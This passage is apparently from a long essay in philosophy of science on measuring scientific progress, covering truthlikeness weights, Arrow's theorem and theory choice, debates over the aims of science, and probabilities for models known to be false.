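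His requirement that rival theories answer the same question is more useful. If we ask whether it is hot, whether it is raining and whether it is windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" gives two correct answers and "cold, dry and still" gives none. Miller's vocabulary corresponds to a different list of questions, and a report can do better on one list than on another without paradox. This seems to be the best reply to Miller, but it means that "What is the weather like?" isn't definite enough to settle which report is closer to the truth.

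### How bad is a mistake?

Suppose we agree on the list. We still have to decide how much a mistake should cost. On the φ-weighted measure, φ sets this cost. If there are n basic facts, and a theory makes claims about k of them and gets f wrong, its score is

[k − (1 + φ) × f] ÷ n.

When two theories make equally many claims, the one with fewer mistakes scores higher whatever φ is. The choice of φ matters only when one theory makes more claims than the other, which is common when science advances. Suppose there are 20 basic facts. An old theory makes 10 claims, of which one is wrong, and a new theory makes 18, of which four are wrong. The old theory scores (9 − φ)/20 and the new one (14 − 4φ)/20, so the new theory is better if φ is below 5/3 and worse if it is above.

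One possible mathematical reason to set φ at 1 is that Cevolani and Festa's extended version of the measure then ranks claims exactly as averaging does. Anyone persuaded by Oddie's principles for averaging therefore has a reason to choose that value. This reason won't convince Niiniluoto, who isn't persuaded by averaging.

We could instead ask how sure a scientist should be before adding a claim to a theory. If her credence in the claim is p, adding it changes the theory's expected score by [p − φ(1 − p)]/n. This is an improvement only if

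p > φ ÷ (1 + φ).

With φ at 1, she should add any claim that is more likely true than not. With φ at 3, she needs a credence above 0.75, and with φ at 19, above 0.95. Levi said that scientists have to "gamble with truth" to learn anything interesting, and φ determines how much they should gamble. A geologist listing places to drill for water can include some doubtful ones, but an engineer listing the pillars that will hold up a roof can't. Their standards differ because the consequences of a mistake differ, and facts about the water or the pillars don't determine whether a mistake should count for one or three times as much as a correct claim.

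A believer in truthlikeness could avoid the choice by relying only on comparisons that hold for every positive φ. "Hot and rainy" is then closer to the truth than "hot", and "cold, rainy and windy" is closer than "cold, dry and windy". But this leaves "hot" and "cold, rainy and windy" unranked, and Popper wanted the notion of truthlikeness for this sort of case, where an informative falsehood is compared with a vague truth.

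### Romero's weights

Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, makes choices of this kind explicit. He doesn't measure distance from the whole truth. He estimates how well a set of specific claims fits the facts, using the available evidence. For a claim that some quantity has the value μ, when the best measurement gives e, the score is

V = 1 − |μ − e| ÷ s,

with a minimum of 0. Here s is a scale that says how large an error has to be before the claim gets no credit. For example, astronomers have inferred from X-ray observations that the star ζ Puppis loses about 3.5 millionths of a solar mass a year. If we take the measured value as the scale, a claim of 4.0 millionths scores about 0.86. This isn't the probability that the claim is true.

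To score several claims together, Romero gives each a relevance weight r between 0 and 1 and takes the weighted average:

V = Σ rᵢVᵢ ÷ Σ rᵢ.

He uses the weights to stop irrelevant truths from raising the score of a bad answer. Suppose a laboratory report predicts that a specimen has a resistance of 10 ohms, but the measured value is 100, so the prediction scores 0.1. The report also correctly describes nine marks on the specimen's holder. A plain average of the ten claims would be 0.91. If the marks have no bearing on the resistance, their weight is 0 and the score stays at 0.1, however many of them the report describes. But this protection is complete only if the weight is exactly 0. Ninety correct claims weighted 0.1 each would bring the score back up to 0.91.

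Relevant truths can still make up for a serious error. If ten claims have equal weight, and nine are exactly right while the tenth scores 0, the average is 0.9, even if the tenth matters most. Giving the tenth claim more weight lowers the average, but the other claims can still compensate for the error. Romero therefore says that researchers should check any indispensable requirement separately.

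Romero's example of two rival descriptions of a circuit shows how much depends on the choices. The measured resistances are 100 and 200 ohms. Description A gives 90 and 240, and description B gives 98 and 250, so B is closer on the first resistance and A on the second. Romero calculates the first two rows of the table below, and the other rows apply alternatives he discusses to the same numbers.

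| How we score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| errors relative to the measured values, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.865 | B |
| errors relative to an operating range of 200 ohms, equal weights | 0.875 | 0.87 | A |
| as in the first row, but a quarter of the weight on the first resistance | 0.825 | 0.81 | A |
| as in the first row, but squaring each relative error | 0.975 | 0.969 | A |
| as in the first row, but taking the lower score instead of the average | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |

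With the first scale, the ranking changes when the weight on the first resistance falls below 5/13. If the application requires the second prediction to be within 20 ohms of the measured value, both descriptions fail despite their high averages.

The choice of basic claims affects the score even without strange predicates. "The second resistance is 240 ohms" is equivalent to "it is at least 240 ohms, and it is at most 240 ohms". The single claim scores 0.8. If it is split into two claims, the first scores 0.8 and the second, which is true, scores 1. This raises A's score from 0.85 to 0.90, although A still describes the same circuit.

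Romero admits he has no universal method for choosing basic claims, scales or weights. He wants researchers to justify these choices by the scientific problem, to choose scales before seeing which description they favour, and to test whether the result holds under other defensible choices. If researchers can defend only a distinction between relevant and irrelevant claims, they should give these weights of 1 and 0. This advice is sensible, but it may leave A and B unranked.

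Romero's theory also avoids choosing φ. Omissions don't lower a theory's score, so "hot" would score 1, the same as "hot, rainy and windy". He asks researchers to report separately how much of a question a theory covers, but anyone who wants to judge overall progress must still decide how much extra error to accept for a given gain in coverage.

### Relative to a question or relative to a use

Romero's weights depend on a "scientific problem", but a problem can be a question people want to answer or a task they want to carry out. The marks on the holder are irrelevant to the question of what the specimen's resistance is, but central to whether the holder meets its specifications. The tolerance of 20 ohms, however, comes from what someone intends to do with the circuit.

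Suppose a river is 1 metre deep at a crossing. One guidebook gives the depth as 0.8 metres and another as 1.3 metres. The first is closer to the truth, but a hiker who can safely wade through at most 0.9 metres of water is better off with the second, because it would keep her out of the river. A skipper whose boat needs 1.1 metres is better off with the first, because the second would lead him to run aground. Which answer to the same question is more useful therefore depends on who is using it.

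On the truthlikeness view, closeness to the truth can be relative to a question, since the world still determines which answer to that question is closer. But it can't be relative to a use, because the first guidebook would then be both closer to the truth than the second and further from it. Niiniluoto treats simplicity, manageability and social relevance as secondary aims that applied science may have. Heather Douglas defines scientific progress as a growing capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene, but Niiniluoto thinks she confuses it with technological progress.

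A believer in truthlikeness could try to treat the hiker's use as a question, namely whether the water is deeper than 0.9 metres. On that question, the second guidebook is right and the first is wrong. This works for many uses. But if he adapts the question to every user, he will agree with the pluralist about most rankings, and he can rank very little from the facts until users have explained what they need. Some advantages also can't be restated as better answers to a question. A depth chart that a skipper can read at a glance is more useful than a long table with the same figures, but it doesn't answer any question about the river more accurately.

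So the truthlikeness view needs weights that come from the question alone. We can test whether a weight does by asking whether someone could justify it without mentioning what anybody will do with the answer. Giving the marks on the holder a weight of 0 passes, because they have nothing to do with the specimen's resistance. Counting rain rather than Minnesotan weather also passes if we asked about rain. But asking for two resistances doesn't make one more important than the other, and asking about the weather doesn't tell us how much worse a mistake is than silence. For these weights, a believer in truthlikeness can adopt a convention, such as equal weights and a φ of 1, or leave some theories unranked. If he chooses them by the consequences of error, as the engineer does with the pillars, he is judging theories partly by their use.

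## Whether several criteria can be combined into one verdict

A pluralist who judges theories by informativeness, scope and usefulness also needs weights for these criteria to say which theory is better overall, unless one theory dominates the other. One theory dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In that case, nobody who accepts the criteria has a reason to prefer the dominated theory.

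Dominance leaves most comparisons undecided. Suppose two theories are equally likely to do better on any criterion, and the criteria are independent. With three criteria, one theory does better on all of them only a quarter of the time, and with five, one time in sixteen. Even Newton's mechanics doesn't dominate Galileo's law of falling bodies if simplicity is among the criteria. Newton's theory covers far more, but Galileo's law is easier to state and use.

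Weights can decide the remaining cases. Suppose theories A and B have these scores:

| Theory | Informativeness | Scope | Usefulness | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

B wins if the three criteria have equal weight, but A wins if informativeness counts for half and scope and usefulness for a quarter each. If scope and usefulness split the remaining weight equally, A is ahead whenever informativeness counts for more than about 38% of the total.

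The verdict also depends on the scales. If we measure informativeness in units half the size, its scores double to 1.8 and 1.0. With equal weights, A now totals 2.5 and B only 2.2. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until we fix the units. If we know that A is more informative than B but not by how much, we could just as well score them 0.9 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, which would also put A ahead.

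### Criteria as voters

Often a ranking on each criterion is all that scientists have. Kuhn thought that they could combine such rankings in many reasonable ways. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asks whether there is even one. He treats each criterion as a voter whose ballot ranks the theories. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of modest conditions, and Okasha argues that the same conditions are reasonable for choosing theories:

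- Whatever the rankings on the separate criteria, the rule produces an overall ranking of all the theories, without cycles.
- If one theory is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, not on how any third theory does.
- No criterion is a dictator. A criterion is a dictator if any theory that is better on it always counts as better overall.

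By Arrow's theorem, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all these conditions when there are three or more theories.

Majority rule shows what can go wrong. Suppose that three theories rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| informativeness | A | B | C |
| scope | B | C | A |
| usefulness | C | A | B |

Theory A beats theory B on informativeness and usefulness, and B beats theory C on informativeness and scope. But C beats A on scope and usefulness, so none of the three is best.

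A cycle is a particular problem for an account of progress. Suppose scientists replace theory A with C, then C with B, then B with A. Each new theory beats the previous one on two of the three criteria, so all three replacements are improvements by majority rule, even though the scientists end up with the theory they started with.

With only two theories, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, and Kuhn's own examples are mostly choices between two theories. Okasha doesn't think this solves the problem, because scientists often have more options, as when climate researchers compare many models. Comparing each new theory with just one old one, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem for measuring progress either. A series of such comparisons can still form a cycle, in which each theory beats the one before it but the first beats the last.

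A points system avoids cycles but violates the condition about third theories. Suppose a theory gets two points for each first place and one for each second. If the order is A, B, C on three of five criteria and B, C, A on the other two, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If C then drops to last place on those two criteria, A beats B by 8 to 7, although the order of A and B hasn't changed on any criterion. It would be odd if biologists had to revise their ranking of two theories of heredity because a third turned out less simple than they had thought.

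Some empiricists might accept a dictator and rank theories by how well they fit the data, using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha's main objection is that data contain measurement errors. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten data points, so it will nearly always fit them better than a straight line. But if the true relationship is a straight line, the curve has fitted the errors and will usually predict the next point worse. Even someone who cares only about accurate predictions therefore has to give simplicity some weight.

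Okasha's conclusion that there are no acceptable rules is more worrying than Kuhn's conclusion that there are too many. If there are too many, philosophers can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or accept that rational scientists may use different ones, but neither response helps if there are none.

### Scores instead of rankings

Okasha's preferred solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that Arrow's voting rules use too little information. A ranking shows that a voter prefers one option to another, but not how strongly, and it doesn't let us compare one voter's gain with another's loss. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences on a separate scale isn't enough, and that we also need some way to compare the scales.

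If each criterion has a true zero and no negative scores, we only need to compare percentage differences across criteria, as in "this theory has 10% less scope but is 15% more accurate". We can then multiply a theory's scores instead of adding them. In the first example, A gets 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 and B gets 0.18, so B wins. Changing the units of informativeness multiplies both results by the same number, so it can't change the order. But we still have to choose weights, which are now powers. If we count informativeness twice by squaring its score, A gets 0.097 and B gets 0.090, so A wins. As Okasha says, avoiding Arrow's problem in this way brings back Kuhn's, because there are again many acceptable rules.

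He gives two examples of rules that already use scores. One is the Bayesian rule, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the evidence. Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.2, and another has a prior of 0.3 and gives it 0.5. The second theory wins by 0.15 to 0.12. If its prior were 0.2, it would lose by 0.12 to 0.10, even though the ranking on each criterion would not change.

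The other example is the Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. A model's score is

log-likelihood − k,

where the log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two and a parabola has three, so the parabola must make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to earn its extra parameter.

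Both rules work because their two criteria serve a single goal. The Bayesian wants to find the most probable theory, and the laws of probability require multiplication. Akaike's penalty comes from an argument about which model will best predict new data. A different goal can require a different penalty. The Bayesian information criterion, which is meant to find the most probable model, penalises each parameter by half the logarithm of the number of data points. With 100 points, the parabola has to make the data ten times as probable as the line does to be selected. If it makes them only five times as probable, Akaike's criterion selects the parabola and the Bayesian one selects the line.

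Stegenga (2015) thinks that scientists seldom have suitable scores. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha, he grants that Lavoisier's oxygen theory was more fruitful than Priestley's phlogiston theory. But he finds it meaningless to ask whether that difference in fruitfulness was larger than the one between a medieval and an ancient theory of motion. Statisticians can measure simplicity when they can count parameters, but biologists in the 1940s who disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA had none to count.

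Even for accuracy, he says, the usual score is a convention. Statisticians often add up the squares of a theory's errors, but they could use fourth powers, and this choice can reverse a ranking. If one theory misses three measurements by 2, 2 and 2, and another misses them by 3, 1 and 0, the second has the lower sum of squares (10 against 12) and ranks as better. With fourth powers, the first ranks as better (48 against 82).

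Stegenga also objects that Kuhn's values no longer appear in the Bayesian example. If simplicity and scope help to determine a theory's prior probability, we need a rule for turning them into one number, and Arrow's theorem threatens that rule too. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, answers that he never meant to defend Kuhn's list and had claimed only that the escape works in some cases. The two therefore disagree little about how widely the escape works. It doesn't help a pluralist much, because the criteria she most wants to combine, such as informativeness and ease of use, don't obviously serve one goal.

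Grades are less demanding than numerical scores. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes that scientists judge theories on every criterion in the same terms, and Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, takes up a similar idea. Suppose a theory is excellent on informativeness, poor on scope and fair on usefulness, while its rival is fair on informativeness and good on the other two. If we go by the middle grade, the rival wins by "good" to "fair". Cycles can't arise, because each theory gets its own overall grade. But somebody still has to decide how much scope deserves the same grade as a given amount of usefulness, and this decision affects the verdict much as a weight would.

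### Rankings that could not have been otherwise

Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that can handle every combination of rankings. This is sensible for elections, since a voter might prefer any candidate. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that theories are different. Unlike its fit to the data, a theory's simplicity depends only on the theory itself. If one theory is simpler than another, no discovery could reverse that order, so a rule needn't handle the reverse. Rankings by fit are also restricted. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best-fitting parabola always fits at least as well as the best-fitting line.

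Morreau illustrates this with a small model of science containing seven theories and two criteria. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if we allow ties, so two criteria give more than two billion possible pairs of rankings. At most 511 of these pairs can occur in his model.

Okasha accepts the point about simplicity but denies that it removes the threat, because a version of Arrow's theorem might still hold for a smaller set of combinations. John Weymark has partly settled whether it does. With two criteria and no ties, where the order by simplicity is fixed and the order by accuracy can vary, some rules meet Arrow's other conditions. However, among any three theories, these rules order at least one pair by a single criterion.

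A rule can meet these conditions and still be absurd. Suppose we always rank the simplest of three theories first and the other two by accuracy. Neither criterion is a dictator, and the rule meets the other conditions too. But the simplest theory would stay first however badly it fitted the data.

This rule is absurd because it treats similar pairs of theories differently. Morreau considers requiring the same overall verdict on any two pairs of theories that compare in the same way on every criterion. He proves that an impossibility returns under this requirement if the theories are varied enough, and he constructs an example with twelve theories and 52 possible sets of data. He doesn't claim that real science is that varied. He also thinks the requirement is reasonable only among similar cases, since simplicity might matter more in physics than in ecology.

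Morreau has a good objection to applying Arrow's original theorem to science, but it doesn't give the pluralist a usable rule. If the three theories rank as the earlier table shows, majority rule produces a cycle even if the rankings could not have been different.

### Leaving some theories unranked

All these arguments assume that a rule must rank every pair of theories. Kuhn denied that there is an algorithm for choosing theories, which suggests giving up this requirement. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, likewise argues that a more modest view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. Dominance meets all of Arrow's other conditions. It can't produce a cycle, because if one theory dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first dominates the third.

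When scores are comparable, a pluralist can use a range of weights to rank more theories than dominance can. Suppose everyone agrees that informativeness should count for between 30% and 50%, and that scope and usefulness should split the rest equally. A and B are then unranked, since A has the higher total at one end of the range and B at the other. Now add a theory D that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5.

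| Weight on informativeness | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

D beats both A and B throughout the range, although it doesn't dominate either, so replacing either with D is progress on any weights these people accept. A particular purpose may narrow the range further. For instance, A is better than B for a user who needs informativeness to count for at least 40%.

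When a ranking is partial, a series of theories can end with a worse theory than it began with, even though no step is a decline. Suppose scientists move from A to B and then to a third theory that scores 0.85, 0.3 and 0.4. B is unranked against A, and the third theory is unranked against B, so neither step is a decline. But the third theory is worse than A on informativeness and no better on anything else. So we have to compare the last theory with the first, as well as each theory with the one before it.

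This seems to be the best option for the pluralist. It allows for clear cases of progress without requiring every change to count as an advance or a retreat. But where scientists have only rankings, she may be able to conclude little beyond what already follows from dominance.

### Whether a truthlikeness measure avoids the problem

Popper's definition of truthlikeness is itself a kind of dominance, with every possible consequence as a separate criterion, and it can't rank one false theory above another. Later definitions rank false theories by letting success on one point make up for failure on another, so they need some way to combine criteria.

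In *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, Kroedel and Huber find a similar difficulty in David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis relied on the overall similarity between possible worlds, which depends on several aspects of similarity, and they argue that Arrow's theorem limits how we can combine these aspects. The likeness approach to truthlikeness also needs overall similarity. "Cold, rainy and windy" is more like the actual weather than "hot, dry and windy" in one respect and less like it in another. If we count mistakes, the two reports are equally good, because we are assuming that being right about rain matters exactly as much as being right about temperature.

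In *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, Zwart and Franssen (2007) derived an impossibility result from Arrow's theorem, but it covers only "qualitative" ways of combining likeness with informativeness. Niiniluoto's min-sum measure can avoid the result because it adds numerical values for the two, which is how Sen proposed to avoid Arrow's theorem. The weights γ and γ′ determine how much of a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other.

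A believer in truthlikeness has an easier task than the pluralist when a question consists of several yes-or-no questions. The believer can count the correct answers, whereas the pluralist has no common unit for scope and ease of use. But the believer still has to decide whether all the answers matter equally.

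## Where the goals come from, and whether progress is then objective

The weight given to each criterion usually depends on people's purposes. When a pluralist says that Newton's theory is better for building a bridge, she relies on what the engineer wants. If someone with a different goal would have been right to prefer Einstein's theory, progress can start to look like a matter of taste. One way to avoid this conclusion is to find a goal that belongs to science itself, regardless of what scientists and their funders want.

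### A goal built into science

Bird takes this option. As Rowbottom reconstructs the argument, inquiry has knowledge as its constitutive aim, science is a form of inquiry, and an activity progresses only by achieving its aim or getting closer to it. A constitutive aim helps to define an activity. Checkmate is such an aim in chess, since someone who moves the pieces legally to make a pretty pattern isn't really playing.

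Bird attributes the aim to science as an institution. He can't just attribute it to scientists, because they want many different things, such as a paper in *Nature* or a higher salary, and getting what they want does not in itself make science progress. But an institution's aim is hard to identify, and Finnur Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress: Normative, but Aimless* (2025), doubts that science can have aims beyond those of its members.

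Research also serves different ends. Choi points out that companies often do it for profit, hospitals for effective treatments and armies for weapons. Bird could reply that all of them need knowledge, since a company can't rely on a drug without knowing that it works. This is true, but the company wants that knowledge as a means, and will judge the research by the drug. *Does science have a "global goal?"*, a critique of the philosopher David Hull, questions whether any goal is both general enough to describe most science and precise enough to guide research. For example, "find out about the world" covers astronomy and cancer research but is too vague to help a cancer researcher choose an experiment, while "find a drug that shrinks this tumour" is precise enough but leaves out astronomy.

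Even if the aim is knowledge, some knowledge isn't worth having. Philip Kitcher remarked in 1993 that truth is easy to get and that we want significance. Counting the grains of sand on a beach would add to our knowledge, but few people would call it an advance. The truthlikeness view has the same gap, because the facts determine which estimate of the number of grains is closer to the truth, but not whether the number is worth knowing.

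Stegenga also thinks that science has an aim. According to his university (NTU, 2026), his book *Heart of Science* says that science aims at common knowledge, meaning findings that are true, widely shared and mutually justified. On this view, good science must justify its claims but need not achieve this aim. If progress is change in justification, as Stegenga also thinks, then science can make progress without getting any closer to its aim, and Bird's argument fails.

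### Subjective standards

Rowbottom thinks the search for an aim of science is a mistake. In *Aimless science* (2014), he proposed replacing talk of the aim with more specific claims. "Science aims at truth" might mean that most scientists want true theories, that true theories are worth having, that scientists ought to look for them, or that anyone who doesn't look for them isn't doing science. A survey could test the first claim but not the others, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

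In his 2023 book, Rowbottom concludes that the standards of progress are ultimately subjective. He thinks a philosopher who says that progress consists in growing knowledge is wrong if she assumes that an objective standard makes this so, because there is no such standard. Her colleague can be right in saying the same thing if he assumes that people impose the standard. Rowbottom would usually prefer to drop the word "progress" and talk about "imposed standards or values". Dellsén objects that Rowbottom's view gives speakers too much power over what their words mean. Normally, when two people say the same sentence in the same conversation, it can't be true for one and false for the other just because they have different theories about it.

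Besides pointing to the lack of an aim, Rowbottom borrows J.L. Mackie's argument against objective moral values, that it is hard to see how such standards could have come into existence or how we could find out about them. He thinks objective standards of progress are even less plausible than moral ones. Objective moral standards would at least explain why torturing kittens for fun feels really wrong, but few people feel anything like this about scientists who uncritically accept a flawed theory and tinker with its details.

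Dellsén agrees that science probably has no aims, but he denies that this matters for progress. A knife has no aims, but sharpening it still improves it. He also imagines a friend who is trying to ruin his own health. Hiding the friend's cigarettes and taking him for walks improves his health, even though it frustrates his aim. We can speak of progress relative to an aim we reject, as when an opponent of Russia's invasion of Ukraine admits that the Russian army has made progress. But Dellsén thinks philosophers want to know which research is worth doing and worth large amounts of public money. Even if science had an aim and achieved it, we would still have to ask whether the aim was good.

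He replies that Mackie's argument applies to every judgement about what is better or worse, so it creates no special problem for science. As for feelings, he thinks standards of progress should explain milder judgements, such as the judgement that a scientist who dogmatically accepts an obviously flawed theory is doing her job less well than one who criticises it. These standards might also explain why journals retract papers with fabricated data. Saying only that such papers are bad by the standards of "me and likeminded people" doesn't explain why it is better, without qualification, that nobody relies on them.

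Dellsén is right about Mackie, but the argument from retractions is weaker. Most scientists don't want to build on invented data, and this shared preference is enough to explain why journals retract the papers. Rowbottom can accept that explanation, since he allows groups to impose standards. The knife example also proves less than Dellsén needs. Sharpening a kitchen knife improves it for cutting, but a museum curator would say that sharpening a Bronze Age knife damages it. So a thing can improve without having aims of its own, but whether it has improved may still depend on what people want it for. Dellsén would add that people can be wrong about what is worth wanting. He and Rowbottom do disagree about this, but they would disagree in the same way about medicine or town planning.

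### Progress away from the present

Bakshi's new definition of progress also does without an aim of science. Suppose someone training for a marathon, which is 26.2 miles, runs 15 miles one week and 17 the next. We can say she is now 9.2 miles short of her goal instead of 11.2, or that she ran two miles further than last week. Bakshi thinks we should judge science in the second way. On his view, a development is progress for a group of scientists if it improves their inquiry from where it stands, and what counts as an improvement varies with the context.

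Running further may be better for a runner only because she wants to finish a marathon. Bakshi replies that the direction can come from norms within long-distance running, and in science from norms of asking and answering questions. He is right that progress can have a direction without an endpoint, since someone can try to run further every month with no final distance in mind. But she still wants to run further. If she were recovering from a knee injury, an extra two miles might set her back. Choi's example is baking a chocolate cake, where whipping the egg whites is progress and scrambling them is not, though the reverse would be true for a cook who wanted breakfast.

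Bakshi also criticizes the distinction between constituting progress and promoting it. He argues that philosophers use it to explain away the importance of methods. About eighty of the hundred most cited scientific papers are about methods or techniques. One of them, a 1951 paper on measuring the protein in a solution, has about 85 times as many citations as Einstein's first paper on special relativity.

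His best example is the magnets in the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva where physicists discovered the Higgs boson. The energy of a beam is

E ≈ 0.3 × B × R,

where E is in teraelectronvolts, B is the strength of the magnetic field in tesla and R is the bending radius in kilometres. With a field of 8.3 tesla and a radius of 2.8 kilometres, each beam can reach about 7 teraelectronvolts, and magnets half as strong would allow only half of that. Engineers already knew how to make such magnets, so Bakshi argues that building these particular ones added no knowledge, although it was clearly scientific progress.

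Bird can say that the magnets promoted progress. Bakshi replies that if everything that promotes progress is scientific progress, then Robert E. Lee's defeat at Appomattox in 1865 was scientific progress too, since peace leads to more spending on research. But if promoting progress isn't enough, then Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to simplify calculations about particles, weren't scientific progress. Bird answers that a new technique is directly connected to the cognitive goal of science, while a large grant is connected only indirectly. Bakshi finds this unhelpful at best and circular at worst, because Bird doesn't explain what a direct connection is.

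Bakshi goes too far when he calls the distinction incoherent. Dellsén's formula for promotion compares the expected progress with and without an event. It can give positive scores to both the peace and the diagrams, and zero to events that make no difference, such as biologists' choice of "lac" as an abbreviation for the lactose operon. The formula doesn't explain why we call only the diagrams scientific progress, but Bakshi's definition has the same problem, since a grant that pays for more experiments also improves an inquiry. A pluralist has a simpler explanation. Feynman diagrams are part of how physicists do physics and make the calculations much easier, while a peace treaty isn't part of physics.

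### Many aims instead of one

Choi uses "conservatives" for philosophers who keep a constitutive aim and "reformers" for those who define progress without aims. He agrees with the conservatives that progress needs an aim to give it a direction, and with the reformers that science as a whole has no aim. He therefore prefers to speak of "progress in science". A hospital that finds a better treatment and a physicist who finds a new law can both make progress without sharing a goal. On this view, we needn't decide whether a company's laboratory is doing science before we ask whether it has achieved anything worthwhile.

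Kitcher's views changed in much this way. In 1993 he explained progress by goals that everyone shares or ought to share. By 2015 he worried that science might advance on some goals and retreat on others, and asked, "How do you do the accounting?" He now relies on local goals. On this view, a pianist makes progress by smoothing out her uneven trills, without any final standard of perfection, and scientists make progress on questions whose importance comes from the problems particular people face.

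Local aims can be trivial or harmful, so Choi counts only the achievement of good ones as progress. From 1975 to 1988, the American senator William Proxmire gave monthly "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful government spending, often to scientific projects. Choi doesn't endorse Proxmire's choices but agrees that some scientific aims aren't worth achieving. Choi leaves open what makes an aim good, and Rowbottom and Dellsén disagree about this.

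Choi's definition also has difficulty with lucky discoveries. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to get rid of unexplained noise in a radio antenna. They failed, because the noise was radiation left over from the early universe. Their discovery was a great advance in cosmology, although they had not achieved their aim. Choi could say that they achieved an aim of cosmologists, but then progress doesn't depend on the aims of the people who make it. Dellsén's view, that something can improve without anyone aiming to improve it, handles this case more easily.

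### Whether anything goes

Even if anyone may choose the goal, whether something counts as progress toward it is not a matter of opinion. Progress is relative to a goal as direction is relative to a starting point. Bristol is west of London and east of Cardiff, whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, if the goal is to give a town six hours' warning of a flood, a model that takes ten hours to run can't meet it, even if an official believes it can.

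A medical example shows how much the facts settle. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have an infection, and a laboratory has two tests for it:

| Test | Infections missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 990 |
| B | 10 | 99 |

Test A is better for a blood bank, because a false alarm only wastes some donated blood, while a missed infection could harm a patient. If the infection is mild, Test B may be better for a clinic deciding who should receive a treatment with severe side effects. The blood bank and the clinic can agree on both judgments. They can also both be mistaken, for instance if the laboratory miscounted the false alarms.

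This protection works only if people state the purpose clearly, and preferably in advance. A pluralist who lets researchers choose the purpose after seeing the results allows anything to count as progress. A forecaster whose model misses every flood could say afterwards that he had built it to predict dry days. A vague purpose such as "understanding the economy" causes a similar problem, because almost any model serves it somehow.

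Lusk and Elliott argue in *Against global aims for science* (2024) that local aims alone can supply the standards science needs. They aren't convinced by the worry that giving up global aims would open the way to corruption. A hard case for them would be a study that a company commissions to persuade regulators that its drug is safe. If the study hides the side effects, it may serve the company's purpose well. But it persuades the regulators only because they take it for an honest attempt to find out whether the drug is safe, and it fails at that purpose. So we can criticise the study without appealing to an aim of science as a whole, as long as we consider purposes other than the company's.

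### Conflicting purposes and bad ones

Suppose a health service can afford only one test for both the blood bank and the clinic. If it counts a missed infection as w times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is w + 990 for test A and 10w + 99 for test B, so A is better only if w is above 99. The facts determine this threshold, but not how bad a missed infection is. A third test that missed only one infection and gave only 99 false alarms would match each of the other tests on one count and beat it on the other, so the blood bank and the clinic could both call it progress without agreeing on w.

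In 2001 Kitcher proposed that the research agenda should match the judgements of ideal deliberators who represent the viewpoints in a society. This would be a fair way to choose w, and it would stop the health service from ignoring patients. But real people would have to guess what these deliberators would say, and even the deliberators might disagree. His later move to local goals doesn't remove the difficulty, because the accounting problem returns whenever two local goals compete for the same money.

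Research that serves a bad purpose well is harder to judge. Dellsén imagines a science whose only aim is to subordinate most of humanity to a supposedly superior few, and whose members publish fraudulent articles to achieve it. He says that its success isn't the kind of progress worth having. He is plainly right, but the articles are also false, so any account that includes truth as a criterion could rule them out. But research for a bad purpose can be accurate too. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader was looking for insecticides when he made tabun. Compounds like it block an enzyme that insects and people both need, and tabun was so poisonous to people that the army developed it as a nerve gas.

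On Choi's definition, achieving a bad aim is regress. A biochemist who worked out how these compounds act would make progress if she wanted a safer insecticide and regress if she wanted a weapon, even if she wrote the same paper in both cases. It seems better to judge the paper and the purpose separately. Biochemists would know more about the enzyme either way, and doctors could use that knowledge to look for an antidote. We can still think that nobody should have paid for the research on the weapon.

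## How to rate models that are known to be false

It is harder to judge a result separately from its purpose when the result is a probability for a model that everyone knows to be false. Statisticians assign such probabilities all the time. For example, meteorologists can predict a tropical storm's highest windspeed, Y, from its lowest air pressure, X, with the equation

Y = α(1010 − X)ⁿ + ε,

where ε is random error and α and n are numbers to estimate from past storms. The equation rests on idealisations that no real storm satisfies, so it is false whatever α and n are. Like Newton's mechanics, it should therefore have a probability of 0, which no evidence can raise, because Bayes's theorem gets the new probability by multiplying the old one. Yet statisticians give various values of α and n probabilities above 0 and update them as data come in. Linguists do the same with family trees of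 languages, which assume that languages split in an instant and never influence each other afterwards. English has taken thousands of words from French, so these trees are false too.

### The probability of being closest to the truth

In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), Olav Vassend proposes interpreting the probability of a model known to be false as the probability that it is the closest to the truth among the models under consideration. The probabilities of several false models can then add up to 1, as long as one of them must be the closest. The idea goes back to his dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism* (2017).

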